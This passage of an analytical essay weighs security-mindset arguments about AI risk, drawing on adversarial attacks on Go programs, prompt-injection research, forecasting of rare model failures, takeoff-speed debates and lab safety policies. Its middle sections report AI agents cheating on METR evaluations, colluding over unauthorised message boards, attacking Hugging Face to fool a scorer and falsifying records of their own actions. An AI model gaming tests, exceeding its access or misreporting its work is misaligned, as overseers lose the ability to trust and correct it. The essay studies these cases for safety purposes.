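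Their explanation is mostly economic. The controllers come from dozens of manufacturers and run many different kinds of software, so a program that infected one model might reach only a few thousand machines. Developing it would take rare expertise and thousands of dollars' worth of equipment to test it on. The controllers hold little data worth stealing and little computing power to hijack. Criminals also can't easily predict what a pump or boiler will do if they tamper with it. The police have pursued attacks on industry more successfully than ordinary cybercrime. Someone with the necessary skill could use existing tools against hundreds of thousands of easier targets.

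But if real controllers were attacked at the same rate as the decoys, 100,000 of them would receive about 7,500 attacks a year. Dodson and colleagues warn against using honeypots to measure targeted attacks in this way, because an attacker may have been testing a method on a random machine or have mistaken the decoy for a particular target. One person may also have made several of the nine attempts on the decoys. Still, the evidence against a mass campaign is much stronger than the evidence that controllers are not attacked.

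The study also excludes the attacks most people would think of first. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, reached its target through ordinary Windows computers, and its makers weren't trying to earn money. Criminals have stopped factories by encrypting office Windows computers, without touching a controller. The study omits forum posts in languages other than English, and its data end in 2020.

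They did not expect the calm to last. Manufacturers were starting to share software, and one package already ran on at least 360 types of device. Newer equipment also had more computing power and often used Linux, which criminals already know how to attack. Controllers that were safe because their software was unusual lose that protection when their makers switch to widely used software.

### Famous attacks as a sample

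Remote timing attacks, the stray zero byte and Rowhammer are famous because somebody made them work. They show that experts can be wrong to call an attack impractical, but not how often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts dismiss 1,000 flaws and 20 turn out to be exploitable. Conference talks will be about those 20, and someone who learns about security from the talks may conclude that experts are nearly always wrong, when they were wrong 2 percent of the time.

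If Evans had given up at his fourth step, there would have been no article, and the sceptics would have seemed right. Other researchers have presumably spent months on a flaw without success and published nothing. A fair count would have to include their failed attempts.

Rowhammer research suggests how large this bias can be. In one well-known study, bits flipped on all 40 modules tested, and in another on 13 of 42. In a lesser-known study, they flipped on only 6 of 33, and the automatic test on people's own computers succeeded in one case in eight. The methods differed, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but someone who had read only about the first study would badly overestimate the danger to an ordinary computer.

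Records of real attacks have the opposite bias. Security agencies such as CISA in the United States keep catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used. A flaw is listed only if somebody noticed the attack, identified the flaw and reported it. The catalogues therefore give a lower limit on how many flaws attackers use, and this limit is probably furthest below the true number for the most skilled attackers, who take care to avoid notice.

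Dividing the number of catalogued flaws by the number of published ones also treats every flaw as equally important. In May 2017 the WannaCry program used a single flaw to infect hundreds of thousands of Windows computers. That flaw counts as one, the same as a flaw in a program that hardly anyone has installed. A low share of exploited flaws may help a defender decide what to fix this week, but she can't use it to estimate how much damage the few exploited flaws will do.

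### AI and the price of expertise

Many of the attacks that never happened, or that stayed in laboratories, required a lot of skilled preparation. An attacker who wants money has to recover the cost of that preparation from his victims. Suppose 5,000 units of a certain controller are on the internet and an attacker could make an average of $4 from each. He would earn $20,000, so he would lose money if the attack cost $100,000 to prepare. If AI tools cut that cost to $10,000, the same attack would be profitable, even though the controllers had not changed.

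Dodson and colleagues observe that, even without AI, most criminals don't find flaws themselves and instead adapt tools made by more capable people. WannaCry relied on an exploit that the US National Security Agency had allegedly developed and that another group leaked. The author of Mirai published his code on a forum while mocking the people who would use it. An AI system that can find flaws and write working exploits gives unskilled attackers similar help without the wait for a leak.

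AI would probably matter most for attacks that are tedious to adapt to each kind of machine. The FLIPPYRAM software failed most often at working out how a computer arranges its memory. Heckel and colleagues estimate that better techniques could raise the share of vulnerable systems from 10–20 percent to 20–40 percent. Attacks on controllers are similarly difficult to adapt because an attacker has to study each manufacturer's software separately.

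Other limits depend much less on expertise. The OpenSSH server accepts only 100 connections every two minutes, however skilled the attacker is. At an average of 20,000 tries, the attack takes more than six hours. A better attacker might need fewer tries, and Qualys's researchers suggested, perhaps jokingly, that deep learning could help with the timing. An AI that writes exploits also doesn't provide a buyer for stolen data or someone to launder the money.

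Defenders can use the same tools, and their task is sometimes easier. The OpenSSH flaw came from one accidental deletion in October 2020, and Qualys reported it nearly four years later. An inexpensive automatic reviewer could have checked that change the same day. Defenders have less of an advantage with industrial controllers, because finding a flaw protects nobody until the owner installs the fix, and most owners in the Cambridge study never installed one.

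Cheaper expertise is also a problem for anyone who has ranked threats one by one. A defender may have dismissed fifty attacks because each would take a specialist several months. All fifty dismissals depend on the price of specialists, so if it falls far enough, many of the attacks will become worth attempting at about the same time, much as one person who could read the raw disk compromised all seven of Amber's keys. If she wrote down her reason for dismissing each attack, she can at least tell which ones to reconsider. An attack she dismissed because nobody could make money from it can probably stay dismissed.

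## Whether AI systems seek out rare failures by themselves

Every attack in the last section involved a person who wanted to break something. An AI system may have no such attacker. In that case, Yudkowsky's argument for treating its rare failures like security holes requires something else to find them, and he thinks the AI's own optimisation will. In the comments on Arbital's article about the AI safety mindset, Christiano objected that this claim mixes two worries.

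### Too much of the right goal, or the wrong goal

Designers may optimise a system for some goal, get exactly that, and be unhappy with the result. Arbital's article gives the example of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, who thought that an AI driven to get better at compressing its sensory data would do science and create art. Both would help it a little, but it could score far higher by building devices that send it encrypted streams of zeros and later reveal the key. The streams look like noise until the key arrives, and then they compress to almost nothing.

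The other worry is that designers optimise a system for X and get one that pursues a different goal, Y, that was correlated with X during training.

Christiano finds the security analogy intuitive and "pretty defensible" when the problem is too much X, where X is whatever the system maximises, because the analogy then assumes only that a maximiser might maximise very well. Calling a cipher secure implies that every attack within an opponent's reach will fail. Similarly, saying that pursuing X will lead to science and art implies that nothing else scores higher on X. A single counterexample disproves either claim, and a powerful search may find one that the designer missed, even without malicious intent.

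He agrees that a system with the wrong goal is also a problem, and perhaps a very common one. But he doesn't see why it resembles a contest with an intelligent opponent, and he thought Arbital's article assumed this without arguing for it. Training doesn't search for Y, as Shlegeris later recognised when he distinguished training from an adversary.

The reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, adds a difficulty to the first worry. If designers amend X to rule out a flaw they have noticed, the system tends to move to the nearest strategy that the amendment doesn't cover. He also thinks systems end up with the wrong goal by default. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up with no explicit drive to do so. He sees a resemblance to security because a sufficiently advanced system with goal Y may pretend to have goal X. Designers who have fixed every difference between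 X and Y that they could see may still have missed some, just as a programmer who has fixed every hole he knows about may have missed others.

This answers only part of the objection, because it doesn't show that training seeks out rare failures and it applies only to systems that are able and inclined to pretend. But if Yudkowsky is right, we should expect capable AI systems to sometimes work against the checks on them without anyone urging them to.

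An AI system can also run into rare failures in more ordinary ways, when an outsider searches for them or when so many people use the system that they occur by chance. Heavy use isn't strictly selection, because it doesn't make a failure more likely on any given try, but a designer who assumed the failure would never happen will be just as wrong.

### Attackers against superhuman Go programs

The best Go programs should be hard for an outsider to exploit, because they play far better than any human and learned by playing against themselves, which tends to expose easily exploited weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program could make only legal moves, but it could also query KataGo's neural network to see how KataGo would respond to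 a position.

Training their first attacker took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers blocked that trick and trained another attacker, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Both attackers play Go badly enough that amateurs can beat them.

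KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor and still hadn't learned to protect its rings. An ordinary opponent would seldom have exposed this weakness, but an attacker that searched for one could exploit it in nearly every game. Human experts then learned the strategy and used it to beat several Go programs without a computer's help. The case resembles Coral's example of the bad kilobyte because in both, an outsider searches for the weakness, and KataGo did nothing to seek out its own failure.

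KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But the researchers then trained that attacker further, using 8 percent as much computation as the defence had, and it won 92 percent of its games. Another attacker found a new kind of mistake, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.

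For the second defence, an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds. The final defender could beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent of games at a moderate search setting. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the network's structure caused the weakness, but the ring attack still worked.

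The defences helped somewhat. The newest network the researchers tested, from May 2024, lost 56 percent of games to the best attacker when it searched heavily. The researchers think the extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. Nobody seems to have published a later test in which a Go program withstood newly trained attackers, though current programs may be better than those from 2024.

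Outsiders attack AI agents in a similar way through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated attacker that adapts to whatever defence it meets. If developers train a new detector on its attacks, the attacker repeats the process against that detector. The two defences that held up best, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where an agent may get the information it acts on. This removes the need to recognise malicious text, much as password hashing removes the need to keep the password file secret. *AutoDojo* counts an attack as possible after one success, so its results are better evidence of what a persistent attacker can do than of how often anyone will do it.

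### From a small test to billions of queries

If a chatbot answers a billion queries a day, a failure with a one-in-a-trillion chance per query will happen about once every three years, even if nobody looks for it. Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, so they may never see failures that users will meet within hours.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures from a small test. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that produces a safe answer today may produce a dangerous one tomorrow. Instead of recording whether the model misbehaved once, the researchers estimated the probability p that it would misbehave on each query. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the largest values of p. The researchers therefore measured how quickly the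 largest values rise as the number of queries grows, and extended the trend:

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

Here Q(n) is the probability of misbehaviour that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. The constants C and k come from the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one test query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these chances are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk in size by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, one query in 10,000 will have at least about a 0.2 percent chance, and one in 100,000 at least about 1.7 percent. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see nothing wrong, but the worst of 100,000 queries would typically produce the behaviour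 about once in 60 attempts.

The formula for repeated tries, with a different p for each query, gives the chance that at least one query goes wrong. That chance can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 percent were. The method underestimated the danger in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer whose test found no failures would otherwise have very little basis for an estimate.

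The researchers also gave a model many roles, such as a health assistant, and predicted how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The predictions were off by about five percentage points on average. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choices on these questions might not match what it does in open-ended work.

Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, but going from a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. They also assumed that users would keep asking the same kinds of questions and that attackers would not adapt to the model. The attackers in the Go experiments did adapt, and no forecast based on KataGo's ordinary games would have predicted a 97 percent loss rate. Such assumptions may also fail for an AI agent that works on its own for hours, because its choices affect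 which situations it meets.

Jones and colleagues point out that searching directly for failures can turn up ones too rare to ever occur in practice, and can miss common ones if the search is in the wrong place.

### Cheating on METR's tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task didn't allow. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

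The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The gap between 11 and 270 hours doesn't necessarily mean that cheating was common. METR has few long tasks, and without the cheating attempts it had no data for several of the informative ones, so cheating on a handful of tasks could have moved the estimate a great deal. METR doesn't publish the rate of cheating, and it believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect that rate.

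Even so, this is evidence of selection. Someone who worked on the tasks as METR intended would be unlikely to come across flaws in the scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol found such flaws and used them to get hidden information about the tests or expected answers, which is hard to explain as chance.

It is harder to say which of Christiano's two worries the cheating illustrates. METR wanted the model to solve the problems and used a score to check whether it had, so the model arguably pursued the score too well. But METR was testing the model, not training it, so a high score brought it no reward. This suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned in training to pursue good scores for their own sake, which would be a wrong goal. Alternatively, the model may have misunderstood what METR's instructions allowed.

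OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, and METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests their ability to exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

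METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to all their tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got each answer and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a first-person account, describes starting from the same assumption.

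The scorer OpenAI used made no such check. The agents could have submitted the answers they had and passed.

A defender who ranked threats by what attackers gain would have had trouble predicting this attack, because nobody stood to make money from it and the agents already had what a thief would have tried to steal. To predict it, someone at Hugging Face would have had to guess that another company's agents would try to satisfy an automatic scorer and would be wrong about what it checked.

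Several human mistakes contributed. Some of the tasks were impossible because the benchmark's developers had unintentionally included weaknesses that nobody could exploit in the intended way. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these tasks. OpenAI had given the agents access to a shared service that didn't keep its users apart, and someone had left working login details for Hugging Face exposed on the internet.

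A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* considers the benchmark a significant cause of the agents' behavior. Agents were instructed to hack and warned that they would fail if they used anything but the intended weakness. The commenter cites an estimate from METR's report that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to exploit that way, and argues that impossible tasks are one of the most reliable ways to make AI agents cheat.

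These mistakes explain why the agents had the opportunity and much of why they were looking for one, but not why so many took it. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity to be malicious.

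The 90 percent figure applies only to agents that had already spent hours on an unauthorised message board. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched never appeared there. Some may have had solvable tasks and no reason to look for help, and others may not have found the board, so the figure is weak evidence of how an average agent would behave.

The incident also involved many agents searching on their own initiative. One agent found the login details and later a way to reach data it shouldn't have seen, and within hours hundreds of others were using its discovery. Suppose each of 1,200 agents working separately had a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way in. A test of a single agent would almost certainly find nothing, but the chance that at least one of the 1,200 would succeed is about 70 percent. If the agents share what they learn, the others can then use the same method.

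METR's findings have several limitations. OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine, agreed the questions, and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. The investigators couldn't run the model mainly responsible, an unreleased one that OpenAI called "highly persistent". Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity, so much of the behaviour may be peculiar to one unusual model. The investigators also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the enormous transcripts, and several LessWrong readers objected to relying on a model that had taken part in the activity.

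The finding about motive relies on the agents' written reasoning, which is good evidence only if it reflects what drove them. Still, many agents gave the same reason, and it explains their actions better than a desire to steal the answers does. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. But a list of incidents can't show how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing happened.

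### Pope's and Turner's objections

In 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 percent, disputed Yudkowsky's use of the security mindset for AI. He argued that most fields are unlike computer security and that raising a child is a better comparison for training an AI. Users may try to make a finished model misbehave, but the model isn't eager for them to succeed, and there is much less of an adversary during training. Pope also thought Yudkowsky was wrong to expect models to maximise whatever their training rewarded. Training a model to predict text does make it predict text, but doesn't mean that it wants its predictions to come true or would change the world to make text easier to predict. His advice was simply not to reward AIs for bad actions.

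In *Don't Design Agents Which Exploit Adversarial Inputs* (2022), Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, accepted more of Yudkowsky's argument. An agent that searches through every possible plan for the one a grader will rate highest has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. Turner doubted that anyone could build a grader good enough to withstand this. But he concluded that developers should stop designing agents that way, and he did not think the problem was inherent in alignment. For example, a patient who wants to be healthy has no reason to hide her symptoms from her doctor, unlike one who only wants a good report.

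The Hugging Face incident supports Turner's diagnosis. The agents put enormous effort into getting a scorer's approval for tasks they knew they couldn't do, which would have been useless to an agent that only wanted to solve the tasks. But nothing in METR's report suggests that OpenAI deliberately designed these agents to search for whatever a grader would rate highest. Companies train many models on tasks that software scores automatically, so they may be producing agents like this without meaning to. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. If automatic scoring is the cause, developers would have to change how they reward the model to follow Turner's advice, not just choose a different design on paper. Yudkowsky's claim that training produces the wrong goal by default would then look stronger.

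The evidence on Pope's view is more mixed. KataGo fits it well, since years of training left the program with a serious weakness but no tendency to seek it out. Greenblatt also reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were mostly trying to fool software. A representative example of the most severe exceptions was a malicious code change with a misleading description. An AI secretly working against its makers would presumably have behaved differently. Children also cheat when given an impossible test, so Pope's comparison allows for some cheating.

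Pope's account fits less well with 1,200 agents that share whatever any one of them discovers. It also gives little reason to expect agents to act as adversaries without a malicious user, as these did. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May, so the behaviour wasn't confined to finished models. However, the investigators didn't examine that period.

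Pope's advice also assumes that developers can tell which actions were bad. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. All the cases it noticed were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A developer who relies on such a record to decide what to reward may reward the falsification. One reader asked Pope whether he would still be optimistic if someone rewarded an AI for bad actions on purpose, and a developer could do the same by accident.

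In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR is somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, Pope could reasonably take that as evidence for his view, but METR says it might become more worried. The model might have improved, or it might have learned to avoid detection, and METR thinks evaluators can't tell which from a pre-release test without deep access to the company's internal systems.

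## How likely sudden jumps in AI capability are, and what developers do about them

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had spread a useful discovery to hundreds of others within hours, while the people overseeing them took about a week to learn what had happened. No model had to become more capable during that week, so even a correct forecast of every OpenAI model's abilities would have given no warning.

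### Above trend, or too fast for the overseers

A gain in AI capability can be sudden because it is far above trend or because it comes faster than overseers can respond. To see how the two differ, suppose a system has to improve by an amount m before it becomes dangerous, and that it improves at a rate g. Its overseers then have a time of m/g, and they can respond only if

m / g > T

where T is the time they need to notice the change and act on it. Charts of AI progress help to estimate g. They provide little help with m, because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, and none with T, which depends on alarms, staffing and whether anyone is awake. In the overnight conversation, T was most of a night.

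The two meanings are related, because a gain far above trend means that g has risen. In MIRI's dialogue, Yudkowsky proposes a system that suspends itself, which works however large T is. Most of the evidence cited in this argument concerns g. It can show how often such a design is likely to be needed, which matters to anyone deciding whether to build one, but it can't show that an operator would have reacted in time.

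### The takeoff dispute

AI safety researchers have argued for years about how likely sudden jumps in AI capability are, under the name of takeoff speed. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expects a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even this would be much faster than recent growth, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, and the world economy has lately grown by about 3 percent.

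Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the world. Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have developed no comparable technology. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so AI's usefulness should rise more steadily.

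Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that every invention has a precursor, but the precursor need not have a proportionate effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, it was almost critical but still of little use. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it does has good reason to behave well, but may lose that reason once it can hide everything. He also expected regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker systems from changing the economy much before a stronger one arrived. Evidence of smooth technical progress doesn't refute this view, because Yudkowsky accepts that the technology may improve smoothly and disputes only that its effects will grow smoothly too.

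Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. So even a prominent defender of gradual progress doesn't treat it as an edge case. But a takeoff that is fast by his definition could take many months, so his estimate is not the probability of an overnight leap.

A gradual takeoff can also leave people little time. Another Astral Codex Ten post compares it to Mount Everest, where the height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next, but nobody would want to ski down. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within another year.

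MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of Go programs, which within a year went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If a more dangerous capability improved that quickly, a year might not be long enough for a government to pass a law in response.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) examines how often other technologies have jumped ahead of trend. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump and chose a measure for each, such as the height of the tallest structure or the speed of a message across the Atlantic. They then used the measure's past rate of improvement to calculate how many years early each new record came. For example, if a measure had been rising by two a year when it stood at 600, and it reached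 800 five years later, it made 100 years of progress in five, which they count as a jump of 95 years.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps across 38 trends, each worth more than ten years of progress. It classes only 20 of these as clear departures from the earlier trend. Fourteen of the 20 were worth more than a century of progress, and they came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Christiano also treats nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to gradual progress.

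The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they regard their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. On average, each trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, or about a 1 percent chance per decade. But an AI system has many abilities that might become dangerous. If 50 abilities each jumped independently at that rate, the chance of at least one jump in ten years would be about 39 percent (1 − 0.999^500). This is only a rough guide, because the abilities of a single system are unlikely to be independent.

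The results also depend on how a researcher extends the old trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. Ship sizes had actually been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that fits them better.

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals, which makes its method less suitable for a field that moves as quickly as AI. Suppose the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, has been doubling every seven months and then rises overnight from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours. That is 11 doublings, or nearly six and a half years of progress, so AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate jump.

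AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found no such jump from AlexNet, an image-recognition system that far outperformed its rivals in 2012, although it had only two years of earlier competition results for comparison. These findings are some evidence against gains far above trend, but they provide very little reassurance about how much an AI might gain in one night.

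### What current measurements show

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index. It estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a later analysis, it found a linear rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The highest score on the index rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

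The pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and progress was close to linear after that. Grace found a similar pattern in some older technologies. For instance, after physicists discovered a new family of superconductors in 1986, the most striking change was in how fast the record temperature for superconductivity rose.

Over periods of a few months, the record score on Epoch's index rises unevenly. It rose by 6 points in the three months between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, but by only 2 points in the next three and a half months. Some of this unevenness may be measurement error, since Epoch's 90 percent interval for o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7, which is wider than the 2-point rise.

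METR's measurements show faster growth but are now harder to use. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that the length of tasks models complete with 50 percent success had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March METR corrected its figures for recent models, lowering them by up to 20 percent, and other groups later estimated a doubling time of about four months. Epoch AI analyses the logarithm of these task lengths, because steady doubling then appears as a straight line. On the original scale, each doubling adds as many hours as all earlier progress combined.

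METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In May 2026 it could report only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached "at least 16 hours", and its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how it counted cheating. If the time horizon jumped from 20 hours to 200 with a new model, METR might not be able to tell.

Some narrower measures have risen faster than the broad ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that recent systems performed above the earlier trend on its cyberattack tasks, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

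The most dramatic rise was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions and that people can solve completely. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), also by the foundation, reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September. It scored 99.9 percent the same day with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the like-for-like result. The gap between the two scores shows that changing the software around a model can also produce a large gain.

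### A steady average and a sudden success

Success on one task can rise abruptly while the skills behind it improve smoothly. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and fails if any step fails. An AI that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete the attack about once in 200 tries (0.9^50). If it improves to 99 percent per step, it will succeed about 60 percent of the time. Someone who tested only the whole attack would see an almost harmless system become dangerous, even though its performance on the individual steps had improved only moderately.

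The ARC-AGI-3 scores may have a similar explanation. Statisticians often model test scores by their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On that scale, a straight line from 0.5 percent in March to 62.7 percent on 3 September would pass between 27 and 32 percent on 24 July, depending on the starting day in March. The score the foundation published that day for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was 30.2 percent. Three scores can't establish a trend, but these could have arisen without a leap in the underlying abilities.

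An average over many tasks can hide such a rise. If one test in twenty goes from 0.5 to 62.7 percent and the others don't change, the average rises by about 3 points. Epoch's index uses a more complicated method than averaging, but it also can't show everything that happened on each test. A sudden jump in hacking ability could make a hospital's network easy to break into even if the average rose smoothly.

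Grace describes the same effect in transatlantic travel. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, only a few years' progress ahead of the fastest ocean liners, but it couldn't fly nearly far enough to compete with them. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped because planes had been getting faster for 16 years before they could fly far enough to set it.

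She also thinks that people could have predicted some of these jumps. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must be travelling extremely fast when its engines stop if it is to cross an ocean. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted that the speed record for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic would jump once rockets had the range. An AI developer could test a model on each step of an attack and get some warning before the model can complete all of them. This works only if the developer has listed the right steps, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face took a route that OpenAI had not anticipated.

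### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Few developers say which kind of sudden progress they have planned for. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) do so for Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. They make no assumption about how fast capabilities will rise in calendar time, and they think it plausible that AI will automate research and development and so speed up its own progress, leaving people very little time to notice and react to problems.

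DeepMind's plan thus assumes that the first kind of sudden jump won't happen, but makes no such assumption about the second. Assuming this lets the company test its methods on each generation of models and prepare for what the next several might be able to do. The paper says its approach does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable systems, so DeepMind doesn't try to meet Arbital's omnipotence test. Shah and colleagues admit that if AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

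If progress accelerates, they suggest having AI systems take on more of the safety work. This would shorten T, although someone would then have to make sure those systems were reliable. They also treat a powerful model as an untrusted insider and restrict what it can reach. These restrictions block forbidden actions even if nobody is watching, so they depend less on T than a monitor that alerts a person does.

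MIRI disputes the value of testing as one goes. It argues that many of the problems that would matter in a superhuman AI don't arise in weaker systems, so developers would have to solve them on the first critical try. If that is right, developers may get no warning of these problems even if progress is smooth, because weaker systems won't show milder versions of them. DeepMind's assumption is also about general capabilities, so performance on a single dangerous task can rise as it did on ARC-AGI-3 without violating it.

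Even so, Shah and colleagues want to prepare for severe risks before they start to look likely, because clear evidence might come too late to prevent disaster. They still give priority to dangers they can foresee from current methods, and leave superintelligence for later work.

### Anthropic's margins

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to test a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It also committed the company to test every three months, in case people found better ways to use a model after training. Anthropic aimed to make the tests sensitive enough that a model that only just triggered a warning would still need about six times as much effective compute to develop the dangerous abilities.

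In the worst case under these rules, a model falls just short of setting off the alarm and isn't tested again until effective compute has grown fourfold. It is then still a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. If effective compute grows fourfold in a year, developers have about three and a half months to finish the tests and stop. If AI-run research shortened that year to a month, they would have about nine days. A margin in compute is a reasonable defence against moderately uneven progress, but it leaves less time to respond as development speeds up. It also fails if a dangerous ability appears within a single fourfold step, as could happen with the 50-step attack.

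The policy was meant to act before harm. If a model set off the alarm and the required protections weren't ready, Anthropic would pause.

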